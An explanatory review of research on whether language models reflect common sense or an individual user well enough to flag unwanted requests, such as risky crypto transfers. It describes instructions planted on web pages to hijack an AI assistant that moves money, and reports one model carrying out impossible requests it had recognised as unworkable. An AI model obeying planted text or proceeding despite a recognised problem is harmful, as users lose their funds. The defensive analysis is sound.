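# How well general and personally fine-tuned language models capture common sense and recognise unusual behaviour

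## What is the claim that a language model reflects common sense or a particular person?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People wrote most of that text, so a trained model holds some record of what people usually say, ask for and take for granted. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, suggested using that record as a security check. Before a system carries out a request, a model would judge whether people in general, or this user in particular, would probably want it.

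Suppose an AI assistant that can move money receives an instruction to send most of its user's savings to an address the user has never used. The user may be paying a house deposit or moving the money to their own new wallet. A caller posing as their bank may have talked them into it. Or an attacker may have planted the instruction on a web page that the assistant read. The wording could be identical in every case, but the user intent differs. User intent means what the user wants to happen, which may differ from what they typed or approved. The fake bank call is an awkward case because the user typed the request and will confirm it if asked, but still does not want a thief to have their savings.

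### How a model scores a request

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The products are tiny, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In an invented example, a model might give "rent" a probability of 1 in 4 after "please pay this month's", a surprisal of 2 bits, and "ransom" a probability of 1 in 65,536, a surprisal of 16 bits.

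Context can make a large transfer much less surprising, for example if the user has spent the past week writing to a solicitor about a house. But some surprisal is unrelated to whether a request is sensible. An Ethereum address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, and a model that has not seen a given address before can do little better than guess each digit, so each adds about 4 bits. The new address in the savings request therefore adds about 160 bits, whether it belongs to the solicitor or to a thief.

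The meaning of a model's probabilities depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate what the mixture of people behind its training data would have written next. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In one common method, human raters compare answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more probable. The model's probabilities then describe what an assistant ought to reply rather than what a person would write.

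Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning on one person's emails, chats and past requests produces a personal model, while a generic model has not been adapted to any one person. Pasting the same emails into a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect is temporary. Personal fine-tuning is meant to move the model's predictions towards the person's habits. Compared with a generic model, one tuned to a trader who moves funds between wallets every week should treat the savings transfer as less unusual, and one tuned to a retired teacher who has never sent more than a month's rent should treat it as more unusual.

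Flagging a request means holding it back for a further step, such as asking the user about it or waiting a day. A program can decide whether to flag a request by comparing the request's surprisal with a threshold, or by describing the request to the model and asking whether the user is likely to want it. Either method has a miss rate, which is the share of unwanted requests it lets through, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate requests it flags. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate.

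### Buterin's argument

Buterin set out the idea in a post on X on 22 February 2026. The opening lines, reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent*, define the goal of security as minimising "the divergence between the user's intent, and the actual behavior of the system". Because the same definition fits user experience, Buterin concludes that the two are not separate fields. Shibu explains in *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security* that security is the part of this shared field that deals with tail risks, which are unlikely situations, often involving an attacker, where a gap between intent and behaviour does serious harm. The savings transfer is one such situation.

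*Buterin Wants to Redefine Ethereum's Security*, a report by the news site U.Today, describes Buterin's argument that perfect security is impossible because of the nature of human intent, not because machines are faulty or designers careless. He calls intent a very complex object "that the user themselves does not have easy access to". For example, a user may want to send 1 ETH, a unit of Ethereum's currency, to Bob. The user means a person, but the system needs a cryptographic key or an address, and that key may not be Bob's. Even "ETH" can become ambiguous if the network splits into two versions that both claim the name. Vaguer goals such as privacy are harder still, since a user who encrypts every message may still reveal a lot through whom they write to and when. Buterin compares the problem to early work on AI safety, where researchers found it very hard to state a goal so completely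 that a machine pursuing it would do what they meant.

The remedy is for the user to specify what they want in several overlapping ways, so that, in Buterin's words, "the system only acts when these specifications are aligned with each other". MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Redefines Security as a Matter of User Intent, Not Clicks* (2026) lists his examples, including type systems, in which programmers already state both what the code does and what form the data should take at each step. In a wallet, the user enters a payment and then reviews a simulation of its result. Spending limits set an economic bound, and multisignature wallets require more than one key to approve. In a May 2026 essay, which MyToken summarised, Buterin presents formal verification, the mathematical proof that code meets a specification, as another way for developers to express their intentions redundantly. He also concedes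 that the specification itself can be wrong.

A language model is another specification, unusual because nobody writes it down. Buterin calls models "done right" a "simulation of intent". He likens a generic model, in part, to a "shadow" of common sense, and a model fine-tuned on one user to a shadow of that particular person. The personal model, he adds, "can identify in a more fine-grained way what is normal vs unusual".

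The practical claim depends mostly on the last phrase, in which "normal" is ambiguous. It may mean frequent, among people or for this person, or it may mean proper or acceptable, however often it happens. Neither is the same as wanted. Buying a house is rare in anyone's life but usually very much wanted, while many people pay every month for small subscriptions they would cancel if they remembered them. Buterin's argument is about intent, but it credits the personal model with the ability to spot the unusual. It needs separate evidence that a model with this ability can also recognise what a person intends.

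Buterin warns in the post that language models "should under no circumstances be relied on as a sole determiner of intent". *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users* (Okoth, 2026) quotes him describing them as "one 'angle' from which a user's intent can be approximated". As MEXC paraphrases his reasoning, this angle is useful because it differs in kind from checks that follow explicit rules. The savings transfer, for example, would trigger two simple rules without a language model, since Okoth reports that Buterin wants extra verification for transfers to new addresses and for unusually large sums. But those rules treat the house deposit and the fraud alike. A model is useful in such a wallet only if it can tell them apart more often than the rules do, or catch unwanted requests that are neither large nor sent to a new address.

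The check can also apply to actions an AI assistant proposes, even if the user never typed the request. In a speech in Singapore in October 2026, Buterin predicted that AI will become the usual interface to blockchains, with agents writing scripts and carrying out transactions for their users. According to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he named as new dangers that an AI may misunderstand what a transaction was for, and that planted text may hijack the AI.

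### A model that acts for the user

The idea that a model can reflect common sense in general is older than the post. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how well a model could imitate many kinds of writer, a contributor to an online forum argued that models might also be able to imitate common sense and ethical judgement. An AI system could then poll simulated people about an action before taking it and drop any plan they would find appalling, without anyone first having to write down a complete theory of ethics. One reader replied that the harder problem is getting a system to do what people want, because it may predict their wishes perfectly well and still have no disposition to act on them. This objection applies less to Buterin's wallet, where the model only supplies a judgement and ordinary software stops the payment.

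It has more force where the model itself acts, as Gwern Branwen proposes in *Guardian Angels* (2026). Branwen, an essayist who has written about language models for years, wants to train a model on everything available about one person, including emails, chat logs and past sessions, until it emulates that person's personality, values and preferences. The model would then do much of the person's work, direct other AI agents and screen incoming messages for attacks. When unsure, it would ask, then train on the answer to avoid having to ask again. In the case of the savings transfer, such a model would have read the message requesting the money before there was a payment to approve, and might have discarded it.

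Branwen argues that a generic assistant is vulnerable to planted instructions because it is useful to anyone for any task. Almost any instruction would be legitimate for some user in some context, so an attacker need only supply the instruction. A model of one particular person has more information for recognising an instruction that doesn't fit. For example, someone who is not Russian and does no security research would have little reason to email their passwords to a Russian address. Branwen expects such a model to resist planted instructions much better, but the essay describes this as speculation.

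Branwen also thinks ordinary assistants are poor material for the job. He argues that post-training fits a model to the lowest common denominator of human preference and treats differences between people as noise, although the developers of one post-training method measured disagreement between people as high as 35% on simple summarising tasks. He found that GPT-3 seemed to have a better grasp of "Gwern" as a writer than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, even though the newer model had access to millions more words of his work. This is one writer's impression of imitations of himself, but it suggests that a more capable generic model need not imitate any one person better.

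The essay reports no results from a working system. In the summer of 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype, to be fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of his own writing and chat logs. He argues that no public benchmark can measure how well a model understands its user, because only that user can judge, over a long time. His argument has some merit, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Branwen has also founded a startup to build the product.

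Branwen motivates the project with a story about his great-aunt, who worried about phone scams, stopped trusting herself with calls and had her daughter screen them all. The daughter knew her mother well and was presumably harder to fool. But an exact copy of the great-aunt would have been as easy to fool as she was. Branwen promises that if the model captures a person's values "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself", which may not be enough for someone already talking to a fake bank. His answer is that the model should produce what its user would produce "but with higher quality", helped by more computation and regular upgrades. The model must then depart from the user's judgement where that judgement is bad and follow it everywhere else.

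In Buterin's design, the model provides a second check on a request that came from elsewhere. If one personal model both proposes the transfer and checks whether it is normal, the design also loses this redundancy, because a mistake about the user will probably affect both steps.

### What would have to be true

The claim that such models can catch unwanted requests breaks into four parts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

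To reflect common sense, a generic model has to match the judgements that people share. Common sense here means the beliefs and expectations that members of a community hold and assume others hold, such as that nobody empties their savings because of what a stranger told them. Researchers can test this by comparing models' answers with those of many people, provided they also consider who those people are.

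A personal model has to match the individual better than a generic model does. Branwen plans to measure his prototype by how well it predicts recent comments that it did not see in training. This is a fair test of whether the model has learned how someone writes, but a much weaker test of whether it can predict what that person would do with their savings, a decision they may face only twice in their life and never write about.

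A mismatch between a request and the model's predictions has to distinguish unwanted requests from those that are merely rare. This could fail even if both the general and the personally fine-tuned models were excellent. A model that predicted the user perfectly would give the house deposit a low probability, because it is unusual for that user, but might give a high probability to a fraudulent invoice made to look like last month's.

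Finally, the model's errors have to differ from those of the other checks. Buterin's later rule for risky actions, in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), requires both the human and the model to confirm, in the hope that the two "fail in distinct ways". In the savings transfer, a caller who has convinced the user that their account is under attack has also given them a story to repeat to the assistant. If that story convinces the model too, the model's confirmation adds almost no protection.

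## How closely do general models match what people take for granted?

Researchers test a model's common sense in two main ways. They write questions whose answers they think are obvious and count how many the model gets right, or they survey a large group of people and count how often the model agrees with them. A model can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Buterin's comparison of a generic model to a shadow of common sense fits the survey method better, since it concerns beliefs that people share.

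### Tests with fixed answers

One of the best-known early tests is the Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out in 2012. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the model has to say what "it" is. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone doesn't settle it. Larger multiple-choice tests followed in 2019 and 2020. CommonsenseQA covers general knowledge, HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and PIQA has practical questions such as how best to cut a piece of glass. Tang (2026) reports in *BrainBench* that the leading models now score about as well as people on most of these tests. Models took longer to match people on SimpleBench, a newer set of 213 questions with traps in the wording. The benchmark's own paper,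 *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, reports that people averaged 83.7%, ahead of all 13 models in the first round. By June 2026 Claude Fable had reached 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, and the website Tabbit gives a score of 86.6% for the later Claude Fable 5.1. The human average comes from only nine people, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, so a three-point lead over it means little.

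An answer key records what the writers of a test find obvious, and other people may disagree. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) cites audits of common-sense tests in which independent annotators often disagreed about the right answers, and relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the original answers. The paper's own survey found people divided even over familiar sayings. For example, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

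### Agreement with a surveyed population

Nguyen and colleagues therefore replaced the answer key with a survey. They used 4,407 short English statements from news articles, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases built for AI research, and members of the public. The statements range from "A grain of sand is very small" to "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 2,046 US residents each rated 50 randomly chosen statements, so each statement had about 23 raters.

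The team asked raters whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. The second question matters because people can rely on a belief when dealing with others only if they know that others share it. The team put the same questions to 35 models, asking each question in a separate chat so that one answer could not influence the other. All the models were post-trained, and they ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.

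The team calls its score commonsensicality. It combines two numbers. Consensus is the share of statements on which the model's own answer matches the human majority, and awareness is the share on which the model correctly predicts what the majority thinks. Commonsensicality is their geometric mean:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A model that agreed with the majority on 8 statements out of 10 and correctly predicted the majority's view on 9 would score √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when the two numbers differ, so a model that agrees with most people but predicts their views poorly gets a lower score than the average would give.

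The same formula gives every participant a score, so the team could rank each model among the people. For a fair comparison, they scored the model and the person on the same 50 statements. Of the 35 models, 25 fell below the human median. The best, the open model Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% over all the statements and beat 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of them.

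Within a family of models, larger ones usually did better, with a gain of 8.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size. But general ability was only weakly related to this score. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model roughly a sixteenth the size of the largest open one in the study, scored 80.4%, almost the same as the best version of GPT-4. A model's score was also not significantly linked to how often users preferred its answers in LMArena, a site where people compare two models side by side.

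The score treats every majority alike, so disagreeing with a saying that 57% of people accept lowers a model's score as much as denying that a grain of sand is small. These results therefore don't mean that most models lack basic knowledge of the world. Nearly all the models did significantly better when the team counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world. They did worse on figures of speech and social matters. People also have an advantage because their own answers help decide what the majority is, although the team got similar results with a version of the score designed to remove that advantage.

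A model can also correctly predict a common belief without agreeing with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying about showing up but predicted that most people would accept it. For checking payments, the prediction is more useful than the model's own answer. The distinction mattered little in this study, because the two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms.

### Reproducing how divided people are

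In a second analysis, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a whole population. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, they count 90% of its imaginary people as agreeing. Each statement then gets its own commonsensicality score, which is high when people are nearly unanimous and know it. Awareness here is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. Consensus measures the distance from an even split:

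consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

The score is 0 when half the people agree with a statement and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected others to agree.

| | Survey participants | GPT-3.5's simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the statement | 86% | 95% |
| Expect most others to agree | 95% | 40% |
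| Consensus | 73% | 90% |
| Awareness | 95% | 40% |
| Commonsensicality | 83% | 60% |

GPT-3.5's simulated people agreed with one another about the statement more than the real people did, but most of them expected to be in the minority. The statement therefore scores much lower among them than among the real people.

The team then correlated the scores of all 4,407 statements between each simulated population and the real one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated. The best models reached 0.41 to 0.43. As a baseline, the team repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves, whose scores correlated at 0.60 on average. This baseline is probably too low as a target, because each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so chance differences lowered the correlation. The team compared the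 models with the full sample, whose averages are less affected by chance.

Newer models often did worse on this measure. The correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Many models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1, as if everyone in the country had the same opinion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, since it rewards a model for settling on one preferred answer. This would fit Branwen's complaint that post-training treats differences between people as noise. The study included no base models, so we can't separate the effect of post-training from other changes between model generations.

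Combined, all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, against 17% for the best single model. Still, a model's probability often has little to do with how much people actually disagree, so a check that treats it as the share of people who would find a request normal is unreliable.

### Predicting the average judgement

A study from the same year, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 places or occasions to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. By coincidence, there were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The ratings measure how appropriate people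 think a behaviour is, not how often it happens.

The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average human rating of each scenario, then averaged its answers. These estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages, and were closer to them than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants. In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models.

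| Model | Average error, in points on the 0–9 scale | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Some of the models' remaining errors were large. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Strimling and colleagues think people pictured a congregation reading hymns or prayers, while the models' answers reflected someone reading privately during the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people gave it an average of 4. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the least disruptive way to talk in a cinema.

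The models tended to be wrong about the same scenarios and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wallet that used models from two companies would catch some of the mistakes that either makes alone, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

### How both results can hold

The two studies set different tasks. Suppose ten people rate a behaviour, and five answer 3 while the other five answer 7. A model that answers 5, which nobody chose, matches the average exactly, while each person is off by 2 points. The model would also match the average if all ten had answered 5, so success at this task doesn't show whether the model can tell when people disagree.

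Nguyen and colleagues' individual score depends on which side of the halfway line most people are on, so slightly misjudging a close question counts as a complete failure. Their population measure also requires the model to reproduce how divided people are, which an average leaves out.

The norms study asked models to predict the average rating but asked people for their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared standard than a statement of personal taste. That is partly convincing, but someone who sees nothing wrong with belching in a park may know that most people would object. If the researchers had asked people to guess the average, many would probably have come closer to it, and the models' lead would have shrunk. The researchers suggest running that comparison. Nguyen and colleagues asked people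 and models the same two questions, so their comparison is fairer in this respect.

The two studies also used different material. Singing on a bus is a concrete act that most people can picture, while "Justice without force is powerless, force without justice is tyrannical" is hard to agree or disagree with at all. A request to move money is more like singing on a bus, so the norms study may be the better guide to how a model would judge one. Newer models are a less likely explanation for the gap, since both studies tested GPT-5. Neither tested a newer model, so how 2026 models would perform on either measure is unknown.

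A good estimate of the average rating is useful for a payment check, but it doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose that people's ratings of a large transfer to a new address average 5 out of 9. Everyone may find it slightly odd, or half may find it perfectly ordinary because they have bought a house, while the other half would never do it. A check that flags requests by their average rating treats these cases alike, although in the second case it would delay many people who have a good reason for the transfer.

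### Trick questions about everyday situations

GPT-4.5 predicted social norms better than anyone in the sample, yet it scored only 34.5% on SimpleBench. A model can evidently predict what people think of a behaviour and still miss an obvious practical problem. In the best-known example, a question that circulated in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on Mastodon, whose author had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and found that all four recommended walking.

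The software company Opper then put the question to 53 models (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single try, 11 gave the correct answer, which was to drive. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were correct every time, and 33 never were. Some correct answers rested on bad reasoning. For example, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, which take energy to replace with food. On the ten later tries, its answers gave the same argument but recommended walking.

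Opper also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said drive. Some of the rest may have tapped a button without thinking. Writers of trick questions often assume that any adult would get them right, but this result suggests they should check. Tang's BrainBench, for example, has 100 such questions but no formal human baseline. The best of the eight models Tang tested, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons at length before answering, got 80.3% of its answers right. On questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be present, the eight models averaged 40%.

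Models often fail to use knowledge they have. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and added figures to each to make it look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, pointing out the problem and declining to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team rewrote the requests until a strong model got them wrong and kept the hardest. However, models could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about it directly.

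Some models also recognised the problem but carried on. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, complied in 86.2% of the cases where it had recognised that the request couldn't work. This is a serious fault in an assistant that acts on its own, but less serious in Buterin's wallet, where other software stops the payment. A separate check also removes some of the distraction, because the model only has to judge the request, not plan how to carry it out.

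### Whether a right answer reflects the right reason

A model could answer the car wash question correctly simply by always recommending the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this by pairing each question with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. Someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for instance, can walk. The design resembles the Winograd schemas, in that a change of a word or two reverses the answer. The team started with 141 candidate pairs and kept 100, in all of which at least four out of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. They measured how much a model's choice depends on the requirement:

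selectivity = P(cautious choice | requirement applies) − P(cautious choice | requirement absent)

The cautious choice is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as taking the car. A model that always made this choice would get every question of the car wash type right but have a selectivity of 0. The table gives results for four of the ten models and for the human raters.

| | Cautious choice when the requirement applies | Cautious choice when it is absent | Selectivity |
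|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, although the comparison favours the raters because their answers helped to select the questions. All ten models applied requirements that were absent more often than they ignored requirements that applied. In a security check, the first mistake is like a false alarm and the second is like missing an unwanted request. A test made up only of trick questions would not have revealed which mistake was more common, and would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth.

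Li and colleagues also found the original failure in the versions of these models available in July 2026. On questions where an object has to be present, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of samples. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly said drive 46% of the time on average. Other evidence since the February test is more limited. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a later vote among 50 models of mixed ability, 36 of 49 answers favoured walking to the car wash. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 said drive in the one reply that Opper published. Because the question was widely publicised, it and its answer may also be in newer models' training data, so a correct reply to that exact wording is weak evidence that a model would notice the same problem elsewhere.

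For seven open models, whose probabilities could be read directly, the team varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive". The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas a model whose choice depended on the need to bring the car would favour driving at every distance. The need for the car only shifted preferences towards driving across the whole range. This shift was too small to stop six of the models favouring walking over short distances, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but mostly because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

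A check based on surprisal could fail in a similar way. The score might depend mostly on the size of a payment or the wording of a request, and only slightly on the fact that makes the request sensible or foolish. In the savings example, a fact of this kind distinguishes the house deposit from the fake bank call.

The evidence that better instructions help is mixed. Wu and colleagues report that a short added prompt greatly improved models' results. But all their requests contain a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as a trap would also raise its score. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions for reaching the stated goal. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement in selectivity, and it was small.

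Telling a model exactly what to look for can cause false alarms. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade replies to their paired questions. Given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies correctly. When its instructions also mentioned the hidden requirement, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct replies to questions where the requirement no longer applied. If a wallet's developers tell its model to look for signs of a bank scam, the model may similarly flag legitimate house deposits. They would need to test it on harmless transfers as well as fraudulent ones to find out.

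## Can a general model tell the rare from the impossible and the improper?

The trick questions about car washes test a model's answers. A check based on surprisal involves no questions and uses only the model's probabilities, so it works only if low probabilities correspond to strange events.

### What a low probability can mean

Written as a formula, the surprisal of a continuation c after some earlier text p is:

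S(c | p) = −log₂ P(c | p)

Most continuations contain several tokens, and researchers either add up the tokens' surprisals or average them. Adding makes long texts look stranger than short ones, as with the 160 bits of an Ethereum address. Averaging avoids this but dilutes the effect of one alarming word in a long request.

A request can score high for largely unrelated reasons. It may describe something rare, such as paying a year's rent in advance, or impossible, such as paying it yesterday. It may describe an ordinary event in odd words, such as "Remit the dwelling fee", or be off topic, such as a request to pay the dentist in the middle of a conversation about a holiday. It may also describe an event that is common but seldom written about. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Shades of Zero* that people have more reason to report unusual events than routine ones. Newspapers describe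 bank frauds, for example, but not the millions of transfers that go through without trouble.

A high probability can also mislead, because a model may assign one to something that doesn't exist. Hu and colleagues note that a model will probably predict "dragon" after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing".

### Impossible and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of how well models' probabilities match the plausibility of events. Many of the sentence pairs used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. The researchers tested five models trained only to predict words, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023).

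On 128 pairs in which the reversed sentence was mostly impossible, the models chose correctly 93% to 98% of the time. Average human ratings were higher for the right sentence in every pair. On another 129 pairs, in which the reversed event was unlikely but possible, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", the models chose correctly 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on these pairs, but MPT, the largest, still scored 11 points below people.

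Payments resemble the second group. Tenants usually pay landlords, but a landlord pays a tenant whenever a deposit goes back.

These scores also overstate how well the models would work as security checks, because a wallet receives a single request and has no matched alternative to compare it with. A better guide is the correlation between sentence probabilities and people's plausibility ratings across individual sentences. It averaged 0.59 for the pairs with impossible events and only 0.17 for those with unlikely ones. Wording accounts for some of the mismatch. The models' scores stayed largely consistent when the researchers changed a sentence from active to passive, but less so when they replaced "teacher" and "laptop" with "instructor" and "computer".

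Hu and colleagues looked more closely at the bottom of the scale. They wrote 70 openings, each with endings from four categories. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into these categories, with "inconceivable" labelled as "nonsense". In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. The table uses the opening "chilling a drink using".

| Category | Ending | Responses that matched the researchers' category | Average likelihood rating |
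|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People called the events that the researchers had labelled improbable probable in 36% of responses. One of these events was baking a cake in an air fryer, which people who own air fryers may well do every week.

The team then measured average surprisal per token in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. In all five models, it rose across the four categories in the order the table lists them. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't separate the categories. The language models had therefore learned something more general than how often each phrase occurs.

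Hu and colleagues' results look better than Kauf and colleagues' for unlikely events. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because their test items describe physical events, while many of Kauf and colleagues' items depend on social knowledge. Whether a payment is odd usually depends on who is paying whom and why, so Kauf and colleagues' weaker results are probably more relevant to a wallet.

The order of the averages also doesn't provide a threshold for classifying individual events. People rated nearly all the impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, but the models' surprisal for those events varied widely. A threshold that caught all of them could therefore also catch many possible events.

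### When the topic misleads the model

"Doctor" is a probable next word after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" because doctors discover cures and because the word fits the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated these two reasons by using "doctor" and four other endings. "Patient" and "guest" make the event unusual but possible, while "medication" and "stamp" make it impossible. In each pair, only the first word fits the topic.

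The researchers tested dozens of base models on 154 English pairs for each comparison. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows three of the models, with their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 (8) | Gemma 2 (9) | BLOOM (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% | 99% |
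| doctor | medication | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17% | 43% |

In the last comparison, the impossible sentence fits the topic better, and every model did worse than guessing. Of all the models tested, Gemma 2 did worst and BLOOM did best (both are in the table). On a similar test with 57 Mandarin pairs, no model scored above 50%.

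Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in training. Scores on the other comparisons rose as training continued, but scores on the last one never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse at it.

The experiment covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living being can do. Its newest models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026. But this weakness would matter in a wallet, because a long exchange about solicitors and completion dates makes a payment to "the solicitor's new account" less surprising, whoever owns the account.

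### Information that the probabilities leave out

A model may have learned distinctions that its output probabilities don't show. Kauf and colleagues found signs of plausibility in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes before producing its output. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took this further with 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

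They ran matched sentences through a model, for example about someone chilling a drink with ice and with fire, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. Subtracting one set of activations from the other, and averaging the differences over many pairs, gives a direction that separates probable from impossible events:

v = average of (r_probable − r_impossible)

Here r is the list of activations for one sentence. To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each activation in a sentence's list by the matching number in v and added up the products. They labelled the sentence with the larger total as the probable one. They used Hu and colleagues' sentences to make separate directions for the other pairs of categories, and tested the directions on three other collections.

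In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories. Results for smaller models were mixed. On the pairs that Michaelov and colleagues used, sentence probability was consistently wrong, while the directions were reliable. A more general measure, based on the main ways in which activations vary across ordinary text, also did well on those pairs, so success there doesn't by itself prove that a model has a dedicated representation of what is possible.

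Lepori and colleagues also used both measures to predict how many people would call a single event possible. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

| "Someone is about to…" | People who called it possible | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
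| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The prediction from sentence probability barely changes whether the duration is five hours or five years. Predictions for a wallet could be similarly insensitive to amounts, because an extra zero is easy to write and may add little surprisal.

The researchers found what they call preliminary evidence that models use these directions when they write. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". When the researchers added the direction for impossible events to the model's activations, the continuations included "new song".

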